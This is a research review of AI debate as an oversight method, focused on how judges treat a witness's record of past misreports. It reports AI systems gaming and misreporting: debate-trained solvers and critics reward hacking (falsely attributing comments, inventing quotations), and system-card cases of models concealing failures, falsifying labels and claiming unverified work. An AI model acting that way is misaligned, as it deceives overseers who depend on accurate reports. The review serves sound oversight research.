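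Carro and colleagues found a much less consistent benefit. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The smallest judges had the most trouble, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. In most cases the models probably knew the relevant facts from their training, so the debate gave them little new information, and a well-argued false answer could persuade them to abandon a correct one.

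The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 13.1% to 8.1%. It is hard to say what this means for oversight, because the instructions told each judge to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that did not change its mind may have been unpersuaded, or it may have given more weight to the first instruction.

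Judges in groups are also influenced by each other's opinions. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes after a debate, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again added nothing. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right changed their answers more often than those who were wrong. This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, though the reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges.

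Distrust of a witness over its past misreports could spread through a panel of judges. If two of three judges distrust the witness because of its history, the third may adopt their view without reconsidering the claim. Collecting votes before any discussion would prevent this.

### Style, speaking order and physical evidence

Liu and colleagues used debates about detective stories to test whether judges respond to the way a debater argues. Debaters used four devices: unnecessary length, technical jargon, logical fallacies, and anchoring, which means repeatedly returning to facts stated at the start. Each device shifted verdicts by an estimated 7 to 11 percentage points towards the side that used it. None of the four estimates was statistically significant alone, so the results support an overall effect but do not show which devices work.

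About 30% of judges who read a manipulated debate could later say which side had used a device. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but the two groups were about equally accurate (52% and 51%). The experimenters had assigned the devices equally often to the right and wrong sides, so a judge who discounted a speaker for using one would lose about as many correct verdicts as they gained.

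Impeachment could fail in the same way. If a witness's past misreports are unrelated to the present kind of task, a judge who discounts the witness will be less influenced by it but no more accurate. The result is only suggestive, because the judges who noticed a device may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, the experiment used only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in every version, so the comparison is also between two pairs of stories. Some stories were much harder than others. Among judges who explained their decision, accuracy by story ranged from 29% to 72%. The true effect of order could be much smaller.

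Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found the opposite bias, with their AI judge favouring the second speaker when that speaker could read and answer the first speaker's argument in the same round. The study differed from the detective debates in its judge, its format and its questions, which were moral and political and had no agreed answer. It also found that AI debaters were more persuasive when defending what they already believed, but another AI model rated their arguments as better when they argued against their own beliefs, so a well-rated argument is a poor sign that the speaker believes it.

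#### The diamond necklace

Liu and colleagues also examined the reasons that 242 judges gave for their verdicts. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right in 43 of 56 cases (77%), while the others were right in 86 of 186 (46%). Most of this difference came from one story about a stolen necklace. Heel marks in the carpet pointed to the culprit, but an innocent colonel had worn a baggy suit with large pockets, where he could have hidden the necklace. In this story, judges who cited physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and those who gave other reasons were right in 4 of 16.

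The results do not support a general rule that judges should concentrate on physical evidence and ignore everything else. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence were right in 12 of 19 cases (63%), compared with 31 of 41 (76%) for the others. The pooled figures also partly reflect how hard the stories were, because judges cited physical evidence mostly in the easier ones. Only three judges cited it in the two hardest stories.

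The researchers also devised their categories after reading some of the explanations, which the judges wrote after making their choice. In the necklace story, the main physical clue happened to point to the culprit. Citing it was almost the same as accepting the right side's case, so the high accuracy is not surprising. Relying on physical evidence also did not protect judges from the stylistic devices. In manipulated debates, judges who relied on it still chose the side using the device in 31 of 45 cases.

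The necklace story is still a useful example of two kinds of evidence competing for attention. The heel marks were a trace of the theft, while the colonel's large pockets showed only what could have happened, as a witness's old misreports do.

### When partial verification hurts

In an informal experiment, AI judges that could verify some of the debaters' statements did worse than judges that could verify none. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to create three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a description of the world and debated each question three times. The judge, which did not see the description, was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It could send a limited number of the debaters' statements to a checking model, which had the description and replied "yes", "no"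 or "not addressed".

The table gives the percentage of debates that the dishonest side won:

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Each figure covers 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which covers only 39. For the larger judge, two checks raised wrong verdicts from about 6 to about 30. The smaller judge also did worse, though some of the differences in its row are small.

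The experimenter read the debates in which checking had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. For the larger judge, about 60% of these involved a misleading answer from the checker. In one, the honest debater said a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description confirmed the payment but did not mention whether anyone had disputed it. The checker should have replied "not addressed" but replied "no", and the judge then lost trust in the honest debater.

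About 80% of the smaller judge's reversals had a different cause. The judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took that as a reason to believe the rest of that debater's case.

Both mistakes could easily occur with a witness's record. If the software judge can confirm that the three old reviews were false but cannot check anything about the present code, it may trust the challenger more in general, including on unverified claims about the present code. An overly strict checker might also include reports in the record that were right in substance but wrong in some minor detail, such as the number of tests run.

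Judges in the story debates of Michael and colleagues could also verify claims only partially, since they saw only short quotations, yet they did well. This may be because they could read the quoted words and decide for themselves what the words proved, whereas the AI judges received only a short reply from the checker. This suggests that the judge should see what the witness reported in each old case and what the engineers later found, not just a label saying that the report was false. The explanation is tentative because the debates also differed in their judges, debaters and questions.

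### Training debaters against a judge

In most of these experiments, the debaters were models that had not been trained against the judge. Such training can teach them the judge's weaknesses. In a 2026 experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues measured this as reward hacking, in which a model earns higher rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of solving more problems. The judge did not change during training.

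When the solver trained without a critic, the judge approved more and more of its solutions, but their actual accuracy eventually fell. The solver began adding comments to its solutions and falsely attributing them to the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

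Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the solver trained on the real answers. The gain is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability matters more in practice than the gain, because developers who do not know the real answers cannot tell when to stop training.

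The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward increased whenever the judge rejected the solver's work. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which was often fair, and to complain about ambiguous wording, which was usually not enough to win.

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The critic made bolder false claims, such as inventing quotations from the solution and accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed these claims. Letting the solver reply, which had made no difference with the stronger judge, now made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate.

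A critic trained in this way would probably also learn to exaggerate a witness's record of unreliability if the judge could not check it, since making up a misreport is no harder than making up a quotation.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to guide the judge to the right verdict. They used the real answers to reward it for persuading the judge to accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones. The critic improved only slowly. In a separate test, the same model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so its main difficulty seems to have been convincing the judge.

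### Why the results conflict

Carro and colleagues (2026) suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when it has to overturn a belief. Many of the results fit this. The judges in the story debates had not read the stories, and the human judges of the COVID-19 claims had not read the scientific articles. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, could already answer most of the questions it judged. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

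However, a knowledge gap alone does not ensure that debate will make a judge more accurate. Gemma-3-4B knew less than Claude Sonnet 4 and lost far more accuracy. Such a small model may be unable to assess a strong debater's arguments at all. Human judges also knew little about the topics, but they improved, perhaps because they were better at recognising weak arguments.

Judges in the detective debates were right only about 52% of the time, partly because of how the task was designed. For each story, Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious, which made the false case unusually attractive. They also had no group that judged the stories without a debate, so their results show that presentation can sway judges, but not whether debate made the judges more or less accurate.

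Stronger debaters can help the judge or mislead it. Debate gave judges an advantage over consultancy when the debaters were human, but not when they were GPT-4, and training made Arnesen and colleagues' small debaters more useful to the judge. But the critics in the mathematics experiment became so good at exploiting the judge's preference for length that the experimenters had to restrict them. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar training experiment in which the solver improved but the critic increasingly misled the judge. One difference they point to is that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its easier problems before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken it artificially by limiting the length of its reasoning. They do not say whether either difference explains why the critic misled the judge.

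The experiments also had mixed results on rebuttal. In the story debates of Arnesen and colleagues, rebuttal added little, probably because the quotations already contained most of what the judge needed. In the mathematics debates with a weakened judge, it helped because the critic was making things up and only the solver could point this out. Rebuttal therefore seems most valuable when the judge cannot verify an accusation.

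Seeing two cases side by side did not always help either. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and asked which was better, reward hacking became faster. In the story debates, one of the two answers was always right and the quotations were genuine, but two solutions to a mathematics problem can both be wrong, and then the judge can only reward the one that looks better. Comparing a witness with a challenger has the same weakness if both have poor records.

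Judges' confidence predicted their accuracy in one experiment but not in another. In the debates on scientific topics, human judges who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. In the detective debates, the 107 most confident judges were right less than half the time. An organisation should therefore test whether confident verdicts are more accurate on its own kind of task before using confidence to decide which cases need a second review.

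### Spending limited space on the record

Debaters in these experiments had tight word limits. Carro and colleagues allowed them 300 words in total, and Kenton and colleagues allowed critics at most 150. A challenger could mention three false reviews in one sentence, but a fair account would also need to cover how many reviews the witness got right, whether they involved similar code and whether the model has changed since, which could take an entire turn.

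Discussing a witness's past unreliability would leave less room for evidence about the present claim. In Michael and colleagues' debates about stories, nearly half of the judges' errors occurred after the honest debater had left out something important. A challenger that has found an unsafe route through the code should therefore use its space to explain that route clearly.

Answering an accusation also uses up the witness's word limit. The challenger can say "it has been wrong three times before" in a few words, while the witness may need a paragraph to explain what went wrong each time and why the present review is different. A witness whose present report is true then has less room to defend it. Putting the record in a separate document, outside both sides' word limits, would avoid this problem. It would also let the organisation guarantee that the record is genuine, as the software did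 for quotations in the story debates.

A challenger that has found no flaw gives up much less by citing the record, because it has no stronger argument to make. A judge who understands this should treat the citation as a sign that the challenger found no flaw. In the earlier example of 100 software changes, learning that a challenger had searched and found nothing raised the probability that a change was safe from 70% to 92%. The citation should therefore make the judge more willing to approve the change, although a judge who took it at face value would refuse.

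## Experiments in which judges learn of a source's past errors

The debate experiments left out the debaters' histories, but legal scholars and psychologists have long studied how jurors react to a witness's past. American courts often let a lawyer tell the jury about a witness's criminal convictions, on the theory that people who have broken the law are more likely to lie under oath. If the witness is the defendant, the judge tells jurors to use the convictions only to decide whether to believe the testimony, not as evidence of guilt.

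Mock trials measure how often people convict and how much they believe each witness. The cases are usually invented and deliberately unclear, so there is no correct verdict. The results can show that a witness's record of past errors changed people's trust or their votes, but not that it made them more accurate.

### Credibility or guilt

Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, tested whether jurors follow an instruction to use a defendant's criminal record only to judge his credibility. They gave 160 adults in laundromats, supermarkets, airports and similar places around Boston a two-page summary of a trial for car theft or murder. Some summaries did not mention a criminal record. The others revealed an earlier conviction for the same crime, for the other of the two crimes, or for perjury, and included the judge's instruction. If people followed the instruction,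 the perjury conviction should have hurt the defendant most, because it bears most directly on his honesty.

| Earlier conviction | Guilty votes, car theft | Guilty votes, murder | Guilty votes, both trials | Defendant's credibility (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 35% | 50% | 42.5% | 3.70 |
| Same crime | 80% | 70% | 75% | 3.15 |
| The other crime | 70% | 35% | 52.5% | 3.70 |
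| Perjury | 70% | 50% | 60% | 2.95 |

Wissler and Saks found that a prior conviction for the same crime hurt the defendant most. Ratings of his credibility did not vary significantly with his record, and his record still affected verdicts after they controlled for those ratings. Of the people who learned of a conviction, 56% said it made him more likely to be guilty, although they had been instructed not to use it that way.

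People found the defendant less credible than other witnesses even when he had no record. Across all conditions, they rated his credibility at about 3.4 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the other witnesses. Wissler and Saks suggest that jurors already discount a defendant's testimony because he has an obvious interest in denying the charge, so learning of a conviction can lower their trust only a little further.

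The study had only 40 people for each kind of record. The perjury group's average credibility rating was 0.75 points below the no-record group's, but the groups were too small to distinguish a real drop of that size from chance. In the murder trial, 7 of 20 people convicted the defendant with a record of car theft, compared with 10 of 20 when the summary mentioned no record. This difference may also be due to chance, but Wissler and Saks cite an earlier suggestion that jurors resent a prosecutor who raises a minor offence in a serious case. A human judge might similarly resent a challenger who brings up trivial old mistakes.

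Bellin (2018), in *The Silence Penalty*, ran a larger online experiment, with 393 people in the final sample. The defendant was on trial for breaking into a shop and stealing jewellery. An alibi witness said that the two of them had been watching baseball, and when the defendant testified, he only repeated this. When he testified, 62% of people voted guilty if he had no record, 73% if they learned of a fraud conviction, and 82% if they learned of a robbery conviction. Among those who read that he had chosen not to testify, 76% voted guilty.

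Both groups told of a conviction voted guilty significantly more often than the group that heard the same testimony without one. The robbery conviction, which resembled the charge, raised the share of guilty votes more than the fraud conviction did, and Bellin concludes from this that people treated the record as a sign of criminal tendencies. The nine-point difference could be due to chance in groups of 100, but the Boston study found a difference in the same direction between same-crime and perjury convictions.

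The figures could also mean that a conviction only led people to ignore the defendant's testimony, leaving them with the same evidence as if he had not testified. Among people who saw the defendant stay silent, 76% voted guilty, which is close to the 73% for a fraud conviction and not significantly below the 82% for a robbery conviction. However, Bellin thinks that people also held the defendant's silence against him. In a 2002 American opinion poll, half of respondents said that someone who invokes the right not to testify is probably guilty. If Bellin is right, the 76% doesn't show how people would vote if they simply ignored the testimony.

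An experiment on the software case could have a cleaner baseline, since the judge can estimate the safety of a change before any witness has reported on it. Under Bayes' rule, discrediting a report returns the judge to that earlier estimate. If the record of misreports pushes the judge below it, the judge has treated the record as evidence against the code, much as a juror might treat a conviction as evidence of guilt. (This assumes that the witness is not so unreliable that its reports point the wrong way.)

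A judge of AI systems need not share the law's objection to evidence of similar past acts. Redmayne's reconviction figures suggest that people who have committed a particular crime are especially likely to commit it again, so jurors who give more weight to similar convictions may break a rule of evidence without reasoning badly. An AI witness's misreports about the same kind of code are usually more relevant than its misreports about something else.

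### Conflicting evidence about the size of the effect

Scholars disagree about how much a defendant's prior convictions influence juries. Laudan and Allen describe the experimental results as contradictory, citing five studies in which a record hurt the defendant and four that they read as pointing the other way. Bellin found that three of those four did not concern prior convictions. In those three, mock jurors heard a wiretapped conversation and a judge then told them to ignore it.

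The fourth was a London experiment with two men on trial for rape. Mock jurors convicted at similar rates whether or not they heard that one of the men had an earlier rape conviction. But they heard about it from the other defendant, who mentioned it while testifying and stood to gain by shifting the blame. The judge then told them to disregard it. Bellin suggests the jurors may not have believed the other defendant. In most other experiments, the conviction came from an official record or the defendant's own admission.

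This explanation is plausible but untested, since the London study did not compare the two sources. A challenger also gains by discrediting the witness, so a judge might give the challenger's account of past misreports less weight than the same facts from an organisation's logs. That would protect the judge from invented misreports but also lead the judge to undervalue real ones.

*This Is Your Sword* raises further doubt about whether a record has a large and consistent effect. Stanchi and Bowen (2014) recruited 247 people who had been called for jury duty in Philadelphia or Everett, Washington, and then dismissed. Each person watched a video of a trial in which a man sued a truck driver over a road accident. In some versions, either the man's own lawyer or the driver's lawyer revealed that the man had a seven-year-old conviction for theft by deception, for passing bad cheques and cheating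 his customers and suppliers.

The conviction had no statistically significant effect on the verdict, and people generally denied that it had damaged the man's credibility. It also made no significant difference whether a white or a Black actor played him. But with about 80 people for each version of the evidence, the study could easily have missed an effect of the conviction as large as ten percentage points.

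The conviction did seem to change how people reached their verdicts. Those who heard about it tended to decide first which man to believe and then who should win, as if believing one meant disbelieving the other. Those who didn't were more likely to focus on the merits of the case, and could believe both men.

A similar change could do harm in a debate, because both sides may be right about many details. The witness may correctly say that a function cleans most external input, while the challenger correctly says that uploaded files skip it. A judge who first decides whom to trust might reject the witness's true statement or accept a false one from the challenger.

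### Evidence from real trials

Mock jurors know that their votes won't send anyone to prison, so researchers have also studied real trials. *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense* (Colb, 2009) summarises a study by Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans, which used surveys of judges, lawyers and jurors from felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Washington and the Bronx. When jurors rated the evidence as neither very strong nor very weak, they were significantly more likely to convict if they knew the defendant had a criminal record. Jurors who knew of a record did not rate the defendant as a less credible witness.

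Eisenberg and Hans conclude that a defendant's criminal record lowers the amount of proof jurors require, which is different from jurors treating the record as evidence of guilt. Suppose a juror thinks the defendant is 85% likely to be guilty but would normally convict only at 90%. The record could lead to a conviction either by raising the juror's estimate to 90% or by lowering the threshold to 85%. In the software case, a judge who normally approves a change if it is more than 75% likely to be safe might likewise require 90% when the witness has a bad record. The record would then affect the decision twice, because it would also have lowered the judge's estimate of how likely the change is to be safe.

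The real trials cannot establish what caused the difference in verdicts. A jury usually learns of a defendant's record only if he testifies, and he and his lawyer consider the strength of the case when deciding whether he will. Juries that learned of a record may therefore have heard different kinds of cases from juries that did not. Jurors also rated the strength of the evidence after the trial. If the record made the other evidence seem stronger to them, comparing cases with similar ratings would hide part of the record's effect.

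Another explanation, which Stanchi and Bowen attribute to Laudan and Allen, is that having a record makes conviction more likely whether or not the jury hears about it. Bellin's account could also explain this, because a defendant who keeps his record from the jury by staying silent may lose about as much from the silence as he would have from the record. In another mock trial that Bellin reviews, two-thirds of the juries that reached a verdict convicted when the defendant refused to testify or to answer a question, and none convicted when he answered everything.

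The same problem could arise if an organisation withholds an AI witness's record from the judge. A judge who sees records for some witnesses may assume the worst about a witness without one. The organisation would avoid this by either always showing records or never showing them.

### Mistakes by confident and cautious witnesses

Convictions are an indirect guide to whether someone's statements are true. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues studied more direct evidence, a witness's known errors. The Psychologist describes one experiment in which people compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the more confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the less confident one more credible.

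Tenney and colleagues explain this by calibration, meaning how well a speaker's confidence matches how often the speaker is right. A witness who was sure and wrong has shown that their confidence is a poor guide, while one who was unsure and wrong has not. In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney asked people to choose between two opposing witnesses, a setup resembling a debate. People favoured witnesses whose confidence had been justified, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed.

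Bayes' rule can support the same preference. Suppose two AI witnesses have each made ten reports that someone checked, and three of each witness's reports were false. The first witness said it was 90% sure of all ten. The second said it was 90% sure of its seven true reports and 60% sure of its three false ones. Both now say they are 90% sure that the present change is safe. A judge who started from Beta(9, 1), as before, could count only the past reports that each witness made with 90% confidence. The first witness has seven true reports and three false ones at that level, so its estimated reliability is 16/20, or 0.80. The second has seven true and none false, so its estimated reliability is 16/17, or 0.94.

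A list of misreports doesn't show how confident the witness was in each one, so a useful record should include its stated confidence. A witness could respond by expressing doubt about everything, but then even its true reports would carry less weight.

*Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* describes four experiments in which adults discredited poorly calibrated speakers, but children aged five and six did not. The children did pay attention to confidence and accuracy separately. An AI judge might behave like either group. Researchers could test this by giving it records that differ only in the witness's stated confidence.

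Participants in the accident experiments judged whom to believe, but the change in credibility does not show whether they became more likely to choose the witness who was right about the accident. The mistake was also about what the witnesses had done earlier that day, and such a mistake may be a poor guide to how well they saw the accident.

### Lower trust and better judgement

Sevier (2019) is more optimistic about jurors in *Legitimizing Character Evidence*. In three experiments, over 1,200 participants gave significantly less weight to evidence about a defendant's tendencies than to most other evidence. They also paid attention to how often and for how long he had behaved in a certain way, and how similar the behaviour was to the act in question. A judge should also consider these features in an AI witness's record.

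This finding is compatible with the results of Bellin and of Wissler and Saks, because a record can matter less than most other evidence and still change verdicts when the rest is evenly balanced. Sevier also found that people thought trials were fairer when jurors could hear such evidence. But people can pay attention to sensible features and still give them the wrong weight, and a trial that seems fair can still end in the wrong verdict.

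Nunn (2024), in *The Incoherence of Evidence Law*, argues that the American rule on convictions distorts fact-finding without improving accuracy. The mock trials give some evidence that jurors use convictions in ways the law forbids, but they do not show how many more verdicts are wrong as a result, because the cases have no correct verdict.

In one real case, Ronald Cotton testified that he was innocent of a break-in and rape. The jury learned of his earlier convictions for breaking and entering and for assault with intent to commit rape, and found him guilty. DNA evidence later proved that he had told the truth. Bellin uses the case to illustrate the danger of telling juries about a defendant's past convictions. Exonerations like Cotton's can't show how often this evidence misleads juries, because they leave out every case in which the jury was right.

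Barbara Spellman, who worked on the accident experiments, has studied how people deal with possible deception. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies*, she reports that suspicion does not improve people's decisions and that "it just makes you more conservative." In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, judges who noticed a manipulative device similarly sided with its user less often but were no more accurate.

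Suppose an AI witness tells a judge that each of 100 software changes is safe, and half of these reports are true. Knowing nothing about the witness's past errors, the judge approves 40 of the 50 safe changes and 25 of the 50 unsafe ones, so 65 verdicts are right. After hearing about past misreports, the judge approves 30 safe changes and 15 unsafe ones. Approvals have fallen from 65 to 45, but 65 verdicts are still right. The judge trusts the witness less but is no better at telling its true reports from its false ones.

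The caution may still be worthwhile. If approving an unsafe change counts as a loss of three units and refusing a safe one counts as a loss of one, the judge's total loss falls from 85 units to 65. But this improvement comes from being stricter, and the judge could have been stricter without seeing the record.

A count of a witness's past misreports is the same whether its current report is true or false, so the count alone cannot help the judge tell that witness's true reports from its false ones. It can help the judge distinguish reliable witnesses from unreliable ones, and a more detailed record might show that a witness is reliable for one kind of task but not another. An experiment with one witness and one kind of task could therefore find that a record reduces trust without affecting accuracy, even if records would be very useful to an organisation with several witnesses.

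### Differences between jurors and judges of AI systems

When a defendant testifies, his record may affect both whether jurors believe him and what they think he did. In the software case, these questions are separate if one system wrote the code and another reviewed it, because the reviewer's past misreports are not direct evidence about the author's work. If the same system did both, a history of writing unsafe code would also be a reason to doubt the present change, even if the system had not reported on it.

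The defendant in the Boston study also began with very little credibility. An AI reviewer that the judge expects to be right 90% of the time starts with much more, so its past misreports might reduce trust by more than the juror studies suggest. The reviewer's past reviews are also the same kind of statement as its present one, whereas a robbery conviction isn't a statement, so in this respect the mistaken witnesses of Tenney and colleagues are a better comparison than the convicted defendants.

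The results of Wissler and Saks suggest that instructing a human judge how to use a witness's record may not be enough. They did not test the same record with and without an instruction, but they cite an earlier experiment that did, in which mock jurors were equally likely to convict in both conditions. An organisation with an AI judge can instead ask one copy of the judge to assess the arguments without seeing the record, then combine that assessment with the witness's measured reliability.

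The juror studies cannot show whether an AI judge would use a record of past errors well. The informal experiment with fictional worlds does not settle this either, because the checking model's replies were about statements in the current debate, not past errors.

### Testing a record inside an AI debate

None of these juror experiments involved an AI debate, and none of the debate experiments described earlier gave the judge a debater's track record. A direct test would have to give judges that record in an AI debate, using questions whose answers the experimenters know.

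For the software case, the experimenters could collect several hundred code changes and insert security flaws into half of them. They would then run several AI witnesses of differing reliability on a separate set of changes and log every report, including the stated confidence, to produce a complete and genuine record for each witness. The witnesses must choose their own answers, because a false report the experimenters assigned would not count as a misreport. Each witness would then report on the new changes, and a challenger would debate it wherever it reported a pass.

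In the first stage, the experimenters would divide the judges into six groups and give each group different information about the witness. Five groups would read the same set of debates, and the sixth would read none:

| Information about the witness | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None, and no mention that records exist | Baseline |
| None, but the judge knows that a record exists | Tests whether the judge assumes the worst about a missing record |
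| Three misreports that the challenger chose | Measures the effect of a selected record |
| The same three misreports with the complete record | Tests whether the correct reports repair the judge's estimate |
| Another witness's complete record, presented as this one's | Tests how far a false record misleads the judge |
| The complete record, but no debate | Shows what the record achieves without argument |

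The judges would give a verdict and a probability that the change is safe. Another group would estimate this probability before hearing any report or debate. Comparing the groups would show whether a record can lower a judge's estimate below what it would have been without the witness. Separate groups, or separate copies of an AI judge, are better because people who have committed to a first estimate may be reluctant to change it.

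The experimenters would need to report wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. Suppose one witness is right 95% of the time and another 65%, half of all changes are safe, and each witness has reported 100 passes. The judge's threshold is still 0.75. Without records, the judge knows only that 80% of passes are right on average, and so approves all 200 changes. This gives 160 right verdicts and losses of 120 units from the 40 unsafe changes. With accurate records, the judge approves the better witness's passes and refuses the other's. Only 130 verdicts are now right, but losses fall to 80 units, with 15 from approving five unsafe changes and 65 from refusing 65 safe ones.

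If experimenters counted only right and wrong verdicts, they would conclude that the records did harm. They would overstate the records' benefit if they counted only wrong approvals, because this would ignore the 65 safe changes that the judge refused. They should therefore tell the judges how serious each kind of mistake is and calculate the total loss.

Records can also increase the number of right verdicts when the debate is inconclusive. Suppose the challenger produces weak evidence that is three times as likely if the change is unsafe, and the judge wants only to be right as often as possible. Without records, the probability that the change is safe falls from 0.80 to 0.57, and the judge approves it regardless of which witness reported the pass. With records, the probability is 0.86 for the better witness and 0.38 for the other, so the judge approves only the better witness's change.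 Experimenters should therefore include debates in which the challenger's evidence varies in strength. If the challenger always found a clear flaw or always found nothing, experimenters might miss the cases in which a record is most useful.

False records could do more harm than accurate ones do good. If the judge received each witness's record under the other's name and believed it, the judge would refuse 95 safe changes and approve 35 unsafe ones, for a loss of 200 units. Compared with having no records, accurate records reduce the loss by 40 units and swapped ones increase it by 80. For a judge who takes every record at face value, records in this example reduce the loss on average only if fewer than one in three pairs are swapped. The experimenters could test how close real judges come to taking records at face value by varying the share of false records and telling the judges the share.

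The second stage would test how debaters react to knowing that the judge will see the witness's record. The experimenters would tell half of the challengers this beforehand and let every challenger decide how much of the code to examine. If the challengers who are told find fewer of the inserted flaws than the others, the record is displacing evidence about the code, as the economic models suggest it could. Rewarding some challengers for each verified flaw as well as for winning would show whether the added reward gets them to search as thoroughly as before. The experimenters could also log which parts of the code each judge opens, to see whether the record makes judges check less.

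The first stage would need a large sample. If accuracy without a record were 75%, detecting a rise to 85% would take about 250 independent judgements in each condition, using the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a rise to 80% would take about 1,100. The experiment would need more than this in practice, because judgements by the same person, or by the same AI judge run repeatedly on the same debate, are not fully independent. AI judges would make samples of this size practical, but the experimenters would still need human judges to learn whether people respond in the same way.

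## Records of misreporting by deployed AI systems

A challenger who wants to discredit an AI witness today might be able to use logs from the organisation that uses it, if someone there has checked its past reports. Otherwise, the challenger has to rely on public sources, mainly system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model before release. Recent system cards show how often models misreport their own work, but mostly on tasks that testers chose because they provoke misreporting.

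### Tests in which the testers know the truth

Some tests are designed so that the testers know in advance what an honest report would include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one in which a model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if it doesn't disclose this in its final message. The test measures concealment, because a model can fail it without saying anything false.

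Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gives models an impossible programming task, so any claim to have completed it is false. It has also asked models to label data in a simulated research project and counted how often they falsified the labels.

| Test | Failure rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Broken search tool | GPT-5.6 Sol 77.8%, GPT-6 Astra 1.6% | Not given |
| Impossible programming task | GPT-5.3 Codex 10%, GPT-5.4 7%, GPT-5.5 29% | Not given |
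| False data labels | GPT-5.6 Sol 36%, GPT-6 Astra 0.17% | 100 for Sol, 10,000 for Astra |

The figures for the programming task come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, and the others from the card for Astra. Sol was OpenAI's flagship model from June 2026, and Astra replaced it in September. For the data labels, there were enough runs to rule out chance as the cause of the difference between Sol and Astra. Sol's 36 failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 27% to 46%, and Astra's 17 in 10,000 with about 0.1% to 0.3%.

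OpenAI also tested whether models make misleading claims at the end of coding tasks, such as saying they verified something when they had not. Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. That ratio would be the same if the rates were 40% and 10% or 0.4% and 0.1%, so it is little help to a judge deciding how far to trust either model.

OpenAI warns that it selected the coding tasks to elicit dishonesty and does not expect the same rates in ordinary use. It also left out the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products. A challenger who told the software judge that Sol conceals its failures 78% of the time would be quoting a real figure, but it is weak evidence of how Sol behaves in security reviews. Instructions can make a large difference. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that inaccurate labels would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs.

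### Reports labelled by another model

OpenAI also tests models with deployment simulation, which is closer to ordinary work. A new model writes the next turn of real past conversations, and another AI model monitors it and labels any misbehaviour. For Astra, OpenAI ran this on 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. The monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's runs and 19.46% of Sol's. Typical minor cases are overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, but the percentages also include other kinds of misbehaviour, so they are not misreporting rates. More serious flags were rare, with 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol.

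The sample is large, but nobody knew beforehand which reports were false. The monitor decides which ones were false by reading the transcript, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). The monitor can be wrong, and OpenAI says that the monitor's most severe category has only been triggered by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor.

False alarms matter most when deliberate misreporting is rare. Suppose one report in 1,000 is a deliberate falsehood, and a monitor flags all of these but also one in 1,000 of the other reports. About half of its flags will be wrong. A challenger should therefore cite only flagged reports that someone has confirmed to be false.

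A newer model can also behave better than its predecessor in one kind of work and worse in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) predicted from simulated ChatGPT conversations that Sol would be about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent whether it had completed its work. But in simulated internal coding work, Sol's actions were seriously misaligned more often than GPT-5.5's.

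The same card describes a case similar to the software example. Sol edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. When challenged, it found that the calculation had never produced the claimed result. A judge can learn from one confirmed case like this that the model is capable of such a misreport, but not how often it makes one.

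### How scoring changes a record

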